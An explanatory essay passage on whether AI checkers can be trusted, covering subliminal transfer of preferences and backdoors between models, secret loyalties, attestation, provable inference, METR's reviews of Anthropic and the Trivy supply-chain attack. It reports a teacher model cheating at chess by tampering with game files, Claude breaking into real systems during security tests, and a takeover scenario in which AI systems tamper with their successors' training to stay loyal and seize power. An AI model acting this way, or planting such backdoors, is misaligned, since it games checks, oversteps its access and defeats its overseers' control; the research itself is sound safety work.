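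*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This shift makes the teacher favour owls and, through the model's own quirks, slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same quirks can best imitate the numbers by learning the same shift, which makes it favour owls too. In a model with different quirks, those changes in the numbers are unrelated to owls.

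When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the students picked up almost nothing. Cancelling the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect. The explanation therefore seems right for simple preferences, but may not cover everything that can pass between models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a text, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the best single shift they could find raised the untrained model's accuracy only to 48.8 per cent.

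### Is it only a side effect of cheap training?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that LoRA causes the transfer. They found that transfer was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights.

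The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student named wolves in about 50 per cent of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, and in about 13 per cent when it had none.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the effect in September but found it very uneven. It was strong in Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and weaker in Google's Gemma. Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect, and they don't know why. Even in Qwen, training on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made students less likely to name those animals. These students were all trained with LoRA, so the researchers could not tell whether LoRA was the cause.

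Feng and colleagues largely settled the question in November. Nief and colleagues had trained add-ons of every size at the same learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, but small add-ons need a higher rate. Once Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest add-ons passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, full training also passed the trait on strongly.

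So transfer does not require LoRA, and the claim in Nief and colleagues' title is wrong, although they were right that full training on a small dataset passes on very little. Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each case, so their results show what can happen but are a poor guide to what usually happens. More data made the effect stronger, which is worrying because companies use far larger datasets. But those datasets are also more varied, and none of these studies measured the effect in a company's real training.

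### A backdoor in lists of numbers

A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference for an animal, because the student must learn both a behaviour and its trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained each of three students on about 90,000 number sequences that contained no names or French.

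The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 per cent for their teachers. They never did so when the prompt had a man's name or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2 per cent of prompts with women's names that the teachers had not trained on.

The researchers made the transfer easier in two ways. They kept only the half of the sequences that were most typical of the teacher. They also trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, whereas an ordinary student is trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote. The second step is realistic, because companies do train smaller models on such probabilities. Without the probabilities, a student needed 4.5 million sequences, and it answered in French on at most 17.0 per cent of the prompts with women's names.

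In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess by tampering with the game's files. Students that trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues worry that secret loyalties could spread in the same way, but did not test this.

### What happens after ten generations?

Thompson's compiler backdoor had to survive repeated rebuilds to be useful. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a subliminal trait fades as it passes from model to model. They trained three copies of Qwen to favor owls and continued each line for ten generations. Each new generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers generated by the previous one.

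When asked to choose an animal, the three teacher models mentioned owls in every answer. The first generation of student models did so in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The original model did not mention owls in any of its 300 answers.

The study covers only this one trait, and the trait might well fade faster in a typical line. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. They had trained eight teachers that differed only in their random starting point. All eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their answers that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. A line that started from a teacher with very few usable answers lost the trait.

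The students' answers understated how much of the trait was left. Without Qwen's usual standing instruction, the tenth generation never mentioned owls in 180 answers. Yet on all 20 test questions, its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When the researchers added the students' shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in about 19 per cent of its answers, also without the instruction. A tester who only read the students' answers without the instruction would have wrongly concluded that the trait was gone.

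The internal shift shrank slowly, roughly in proportion to *k*^−0.11, where *k* is the generation number, so it fell by about 7 per cent with each doubling of *k*. If this continued, the hundredth generation would still have 45 per cent of the teacher's shift, but ten generations are weak evidence for that forecast.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy, superstitious optimism, and pessimism about the chipmaker Nvidia's shares. The training texts openly showed the trait, so this was not subliminal learning. The traits mostly held steady or faded, but which of these happened depended heavily on the amount of data. A mystical, gushing tone held steady for 20 rounds when there was enough data. Superstitious optimism grew in some runs that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it had almost vanished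 by the sixth round.

Traits rarely grew. In one set of 270 runs, growth happened 12 times, and it usually made the writing worse. One model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis. But traits grew reliably when the researchers kept training the same model, round after round, to prefer its own latest answers to those of the original model. Starting each round from the original model mostly prevented this.

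### Can a trait reach an unrelated model?

Traits can pass between unrelated models through numbers, but usually only faintly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted a success when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did:

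| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A few gains between different models were much larger, up to 61 points, but the largest often came after such long training that the student's general language ability got worse. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they tried to pass letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, a model from Nvidia. Nemotron scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

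Ordinary text carries traits between model families more easily. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a post on an online forum, describes an experiment by Andrew Draganov and colleagues. They told a Gemma model to love the United Kingdom and collected its answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that obviously referred to the country, but training on the rest still made other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, more favourable to the United Kingdom. An AI judge told exactly what to look for could not filter out the effect.

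According to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found faint traces of the preference in those answers, and people and AI judges could often spot them by reading. If so, the trait spread through the meaning of the text, which any model can learn from, and the models didn't need to share any quirks.

An attacker may not have to write new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes choosing examples from an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers. Training on the chosen examples made several models more sycophantic or more misaligned than training on a random selection.

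The risk to an AI checker is greatest from models closely related to it. Suppose a supplier builds its shopping agent and its checker from the same base model and trains the checker partly on the agent's output. The checker might then pick up the agent's preference for the supplier's headphones, even if nobody could find the brand in the training data. None of these experiments involved a shopping brand, but preferences for countries and politicians did pass from model to model.

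### How does this compare with Thompson's compiler?

Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly, so the tenth copy would have worked as well as the first. Subliminal learning copies tendencies, often inexactly. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teacher models a favourite colour, city or animal and measured how much more likely each possible answer became in the student model. In 75.3 per cent of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

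A developer could accidentally cause subliminal learning by training one model on another's output. The compiler attack, by contrast, has to be designed and depends on recognising particular lines of source code.

Switching to an unrelated student model is a less certain way to stop a hidden trait than switching to an unrelated compiler was to stop the backdoor. The compiler's source code was clean, but in subliminal learning the training data itself carries the trait, and an unrelated student is merely bad at learning it.

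Thompson's attack also has a more literal counterpart. After training, developers often use a compiler to turn a model into an efficient program for a particular chip. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post by Cambridge security researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that this compiler can insert a backdoor into the model. Checking the training data and the original weights would not reveal it. *ImpNet* (2022), a paper on this kind of attack, describes finding the backdoor in the compiled model as generally infeasible without knowing the attack in advance. The Cambridge researchers conclude that people need to know where every part of the chain came from, down to the order of the training data.

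### Could a model pass on a loyalty deliberately?

A secretly loyal model that helps build its successor might deliberately pass on its loyalty. None of the experiments described here shows a model doing this. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI systems take over AI research and tamper with their own training so that later models stay loyal to the same person or group. Eventually the models are capable enough to seize power for that person or group.

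Such a model could write slanted training examples, change how developers score its successor's answers, or alter the successor's weights directly, so it would not have to rely on faint patterns in numbers. This would resemble Thompson's attack more closely than subliminal learning does, because the model would detect when it was working on its own successor, as Thompson's compiler detected when it was compiling its own source code.

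The post argues that a loyalty would have to be passed on to later models to do the most damage, since today's models will probably be obsolete by the time AI systems hold real power. That seems plausible, though an attacker could also wait and tamper with a later model directly.

Passing on a loyalty would probably be harder than passing on a simple backdoor. According to the post, other researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents could put a simple backdoor into a model. A loyal model would also have to understand whom it served, judge what would help them and decide when acting was too risky. Naming the United Kingdom as a favourite country is much simpler, and it is an open question whether innocent-looking data could teach those other abilities.

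Because a loyal model would need to pass its loyalty on, defenders would also know where to look. The model could favour its principal in many small ways, but it could influence its successor only by helping to build it, and developers can control access to that work and monitor it closely. If they use AI models as monitors, however, an earlier model could already have passed the loyalty on to those models too.

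## Which safeguards carry over to AI checkers?

Safeguards that identify a tool carry over to AI checkers fairly well, but those that test its verdicts carry over badly. A user may be able to find out exactly which model judged her shopping agent and whether anyone altered the verdict in transit. She still wouldn't know whether the model favoured its supplier, because nobody has a correct verdict to compare with the one she got.

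| Safeguard | Why it works for software or websites | Counterpart for AI checkers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent second checker | Two compilers should lead to identical files | A second model from an unrelated supplier | A correct answer to compare with |
| Reproduction | Outsiders can rebuild a program from its source | Rerunning the model on the same record | Access to the weights, and a test of the weights themselves |
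| Attestation and public logs | Website owners can look for rogue certificates | A signed statement of which model is running | A way to tell from a model's identity whether it is loyal |
| Outside review and replacement | Browser makers can remove an authority | Evaluators with access to the supplier | Somebody with the power to remove a checker |
| Limited access | A tool can't leak what it never receives | A checker that sees little and returns only a score | A way to judge well without private data |

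### Agreement between two checkers

Diverse double-compiling works because two unrelated compilers have almost no chance of leading to the same 6,247,750 bytes unless both compiled the source faithfully. Two AI checkers reviewing a purchase can only approve or reject it, so they will often agree by luck or because they share a mistake.

Suppose that, alongside the 1,000 betrayals in the example of the two checkers, agents make 9,000 honest purchases, and that each checker wrongly warns about 5 per cent of these:

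| Who approved the purchase | Honest purchases | Betrayals | Betrayals as a share of approved purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 8,550 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Two checkers, independent mistakes | about 8,120 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Two checkers, overlapping mistakes | about 8,120 | 60 | 0.7% |

The second approval makes betrayals about nine times rarer if the checkers' mistakes are independent, but removes only a little over a third of them if the mistakes overlap. The user sees two approvals in both cases and can't tell how much the second one reduces the risk.

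She can get stronger evidence by separating out the parts of the question that have exact answers. Ordinary software can check whether the headphones cost less than $200 and whether the agent had looked at a cheaper pair with a longer battery life. Two programs should give the same answers, so any disagreement would be worth investigating. These checks would be enough to raise a doubt about the $189 pair, but they couldn't determine whether the $129 pair was as comfortable.

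### Repeating a verdict

The obvious counterpart to rebuilding a program is to give the same model the same record again and compare the verdicts. Until recently, the verdicts often differed even when nobody had tampered with anything.

Models normally choose each next word partly at random, but developers can make them choose the most likely word every time. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab used this setting in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) to ask a Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They still got 80 different answers. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

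The cause is rounding. On a calculator that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server handles many people's requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

He and colleagues rewrote the relevant routines so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test, the change increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 to 42 seconds. The overhead has since fallen. Thinking Machines reports about 5 per cent in its own training runs, and the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its overhead as minimal.

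If a checker's output is repeatable, an auditor with a copy of it can rerun a random sample of old cases and look for verdicts that the supplier altered or took from a cheaper model. If the supplier did this in 1 per cent of cases, 300 reruns would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one. But if it altered only ten verdicts in a million, the same sample would miss all of them more than 99 per cent of the time.

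Rerunning the checker cannot expose a bias in its weights. If the headphone company trained it to approve the company's own products, the auditor's copy will also approve the $189 pair, and the verdicts will match. Thompson's altered compiler likewise reproduced itself exactly, so a matching rebuild would not have revealed the backdoor.

Retraining the model from its data would be closer to rebuilding a program. But suppliers rarely publish all of that data, and training a leading model costs far more than compiling a program. Even an exact repeat of the training would reproduce any bias caused by slanted examples in the data, much as rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor.

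### Which model gave the answer?

People who use an AI model online normally can't tell which model answered them. A supplier could send some cases to a cheaper model, or show auditors a fair model while serving customers a biased one. Attestation addresses this with a chip that holds a private key. The chip records and signs the hash of the software that the server loads. The user's device checks the signature using a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, then compares the hash with the one it expects.

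Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's own account, *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), describes a process that comes down to four steps:

1. Apple adds the hash of each software release to a public, append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect.
2. A server's chip signs a statement of which release the server is running.
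3. The iPhone checks that this release is in the log.
4. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed this check can read it.

Apple could still write a malicious release, but it would have to list the release where researchers might find it, so it could not secretly run a special version for one person. Apple designed the system to protect privacy, not to verify a model's judgement, but a supplier of AI checkers could use the same method. The signed statement would have to cover the model's weights and instructions, since a change to either can change the verdict.

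Such a log would make outside testing more useful, because testers would know that customers get the model they tested. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests a similar measure for an agreement between governments. Developers would have to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment to every saved version of a model. This would not reveal the model, but it would stop developers from later passing off a different version as the original.

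None of this shows that the model is free of secret loyalties. A hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does, so it can't reveal that a model was trained to favour its supplier's headphones. Similarly, the malicious xz archive had a genuine signature. Researchers can read the software on Apple's servers once they know which version is running, but nobody can reliably find a secret loyalty by reading a model's billions of weights.

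### When the chip's own key leaks

Attestation makes the user depend on the chip and its manufacturer, which vouches for the chip's key much as a root authority vouches for an intermediate one. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD server processors. They built a device for under $1,000 that observes the encrypted data passing between a processor and its memory. They used repetitions in that data to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The researchers also showed how to use forged attestations to undermine Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

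The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and Intel and AMD say that their protections are not meant to cover physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a company worried about remote hackers, but much less reassuring for a user worried about the supplier, because the supplier, or the data centre it rents from, has the machine in its own building.

Extracting a chip's key is in one way worse than the DigiNotar breach, because whoever has the key can sign false statements anywhere, whereas the DigiNotar intruder could use the authority's keys only through its signing hardware. The manufacturer can revoke a leaked key only after learning of the leak. The researchers did not attack Apple's chips. Apple also takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the process. These measures make such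 tampering harder, though users still have to rely on Apple to carry them out.

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype built with several outside researchers. A supplier commits to a particular model, then produces a mathematical proof that each reply came from that model. The proof doesn't depend on who owns the server.

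Provable inference takes a great deal of computing. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 18.8 megabytes long, and a user's computer needs about 20 seconds to check it. Running the model with proofs took about 72 times as much computing as running it without them, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Few people would accept this much extra computing every time they bought something like headphones. Users could instead demand proofs for only a few verdicts after receiving them, so that the supplier could not know in advance which ones it would have to prove.

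*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes another way to reduce the overhead of checking. It describes two protocols, with different levels of assurance, for services that already use cryptography to hide people's prompts from the company running the model. Both protocols reuse that protection to check the computation.

FlashProve also has a gap like the one between source code and executable. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound. According to Pogorelec, they do not promise that their paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the code that runs all describe the same system, so somebody has to compare them by hand.

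### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Browser makers acted against DigiNotar and Symantec after outsiders saw evidence of what went wrong. The company that makes an AI model holds most of the evidence about it, but some companies have begun to let outsiders examine it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several assessments that Anthropic made of its own models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. It separately claimed that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would presumably include secret loyalties, was low. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this can hardly count as an outside opinion because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

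METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the risk may not stay low as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

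The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still judged the overall risk low, but anyone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR would have had little reason to publish such harsh criticism if it had wanted to please Anthropic.

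METR's access has since improved. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It added that the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

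Outside review can also catch simple mistakes. In a review of an earlier risk report, published in May, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic found a more serious omission itself, before METR had read anything. It had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and had found three. In August, while collecting transcripts to send to METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan covered about 481 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

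The AI agents in the first search may have correctly judged every transcript they received. They failed because they had not received the right ones, and the prospect of an outside review led to the discovery of this gap.

SE Gyges (2026) answers the question *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR's published criticisms are some evidence against this worry, although outsiders cannot know what a more distant reviewer would have added. SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. This objection is harder to answer, and it would apply to any reviewer the company invited in.

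### Who could remove a failed checker?

Browser makers could remove Symantec from their root stores, but AI checkers have no equivalent list. METR can publish its findings, but it can't stop anyone from using a model. A supplier can withdraw its own checker, but that helps little if the supplier is the problem. Customers can switch to another checker if they hear that something is wrong.

Governments could create a list of approved AI systems. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes a possible rule that would require every AI system to be approved before anyone used it, even inside the company that made it. Taking a model off the list would then resemble removing a certificate authority from a root store. This is only a proposal, and the body that kept the list would become another checker that everybody had to rely on.

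Replacing an AI checker should be technically easier than replacing a certificate authority. Working websites still used Symantec's old certificates every day, so rejecting them would have blocked people from those sites, but most of a shopping checker's old verdicts concern completed purchases. If someone has kept the records, a new checker can review them again, as Anthropic did with its transcripts. The replacement should come from a different owner and use a different base model, since a closely related checker might have the same bias.

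### How Trivy became a credential thief

Reviewers and checkers with wide access are attractive targets themselves. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public AI models, and in May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information and describes both incidents as near-misses.

Users of the security scanner Trivy were less lucky. Developers use this free tool, which Aqua Security maintains, to find known weaknesses in their software. They usually run it automatically on the machines that build their programs, and those machines often hold the passwords and keys for publishing software and controlling servers.

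Aqua's advisory on the attack (2026) says attackers used stolen credentials on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also took over the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, a site where developers store and build software. Developers normally request a version of the add-on by its number, and the attackers redirected nearly all the version numbers to their own code. This code sent the attackers the credentials it found on the build machine. It then ran the normal scan, so developers saw the result they expected.

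The attackers had first broken in a few weeks earlier. Aqua replaced its credentials after that intrusion, but not all at once, which left the attackers a way back in. Developers who requested the add-on by its hash rather than its version number avoided the altered copies.

On 24 March, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to communicate with AI models. LiteLLM's developers had used Trivy, a tool people run to make their software safer, in their build process and believed that the attackers had got in through it.

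Trivy had to read code to do its job, but it did not need access to publishing keys. What access an AI checker needs is also a question, since it may see a user's messages, home address and payment details when it judges a purchase. The user or her software could remove names and card numbers first, block the checker's internet access, and accept only a score from 0 to 10 as its answer.

A score with 11 possible values can carry at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information. A 16-digit card number contains about 53 bits, so a hijacked checker that had seen one would need at least 16 scores to leak it. A single written explanation could include the whole number.

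These limits also make the checker less useful. The user no longer gets an explanation that could help her judge whether the score makes sense. A checker with no internet access can't look for the $129 pair if the agent left it out of the record. One compromise is to have one program look up public product pages without seeing any private data, and a separate model judge the case offline. Misleading text on those pages could still affect the second model's judgment, but the model would have no way to send the user's data to whoever wrote the text.

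### Where a proof can replace trust

Machine-checked proofs suit AI unusually well because people don't have to trust the author. A fairly small program can check every step, and it should reject the proof if the AI model makes a mistake or tries to cheat.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic, working with the company Theorem, used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude first had to fix bugs it found in some of them. By contrast, people had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one small operating system. Claude's proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), so nobody will read them all, but nobody needs to.

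People do have to read what the proofs are about. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries. Each proof shows that the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

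The proofs apply to the compiled code, so they would reveal a compiler error that could make one of these programs crash. They would not necessarily reveal a backdoor, because a program with a backdoor can run without crashing. Thompson's altered login program, for example, ran normally and let in anyone who typed "codenih".

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, the exact statement of what the program should do. They argue that writing good specifications has become the main difficulty now that AI models can do much of the proving. Their company sells this expertise, which gives them an interest in the claim, but the Trivy and xz attacks support their argument. Both attacks involved code that did what its writers intended, and their intent was malicious.

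Much of what people want from software has never been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers bugs that break these unwritten rules. Such bugs rarely cause crashes, so the usual automated tools seldom catch them. The researchers tried four ways of using AI models to find them, and the simplest worked best. AI models can therefore help where no specification exists, but their findings then have to be confirmed without one.

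A shopping agent has to follow both kinds of rule. Developers could prove that the software around it never pays more than $200 or sends the card number to anyone except the chosen shop, and that the checker receives every page the agent opened. These guarantees would remove several opportunities for a dishonest supplier. But nobody can prove that the purchase served the user until someone has stated exactly what would serve her.

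### Is a flawed checker better than none?

A reasonable objection is that this standard is too high for AI checkers. Most people are poor at noticing when an AI model is steering them, so even a mediocre checker might protect them better than their own judgement.

The objection is strong for honest mistakes. In the experiment with sponsored e-books, about 78 per cent of the persuasive chatbot's users did not report noticing any bias. If we assume, very roughly, that the same share would fall for a bad recommendation without a checker, and that a checker's approval would raise this to 95 per cent, then the checker reduces harm if it catches more than 1 − 0.78/0.95, or about 18 per cent, of the bad cases. Most of the models in the studies of AI judges would probably catch more than that. To help people who rarely fall for bad recommendations on their own, a checker would have to catch a much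 larger share.

Volume also favours AI checkers, because the realistic alternative is often no check at all. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic. A person spending five minutes on each would need more than 400 years of full-time work.

The objection is much weaker if someone controls the checker and wants it to fail. On the same rough figures, if a headphone supplier has trained the checker to approve the supplier's own products, the share of users who fall for a bad recommendation of those headphones rises from 78 to 95 per cent, however accurately the checker judges other companies' products. A good record on those other products makes the problem worse because it gives people a reason to trust the checker's approval.

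Users can get much of the benefit of an AI checker with less of the risk by giving more weight to its warnings than to its approvals. A good warning includes evidence that the user can confirm in a minute, such as a link to a similar product that costs $60 less and has a longer battery life. An approval gives the user nothing similar to confirm. A biased checker could still mislead users by warning only about rival brands, but they could check each of those warnings against the product page.
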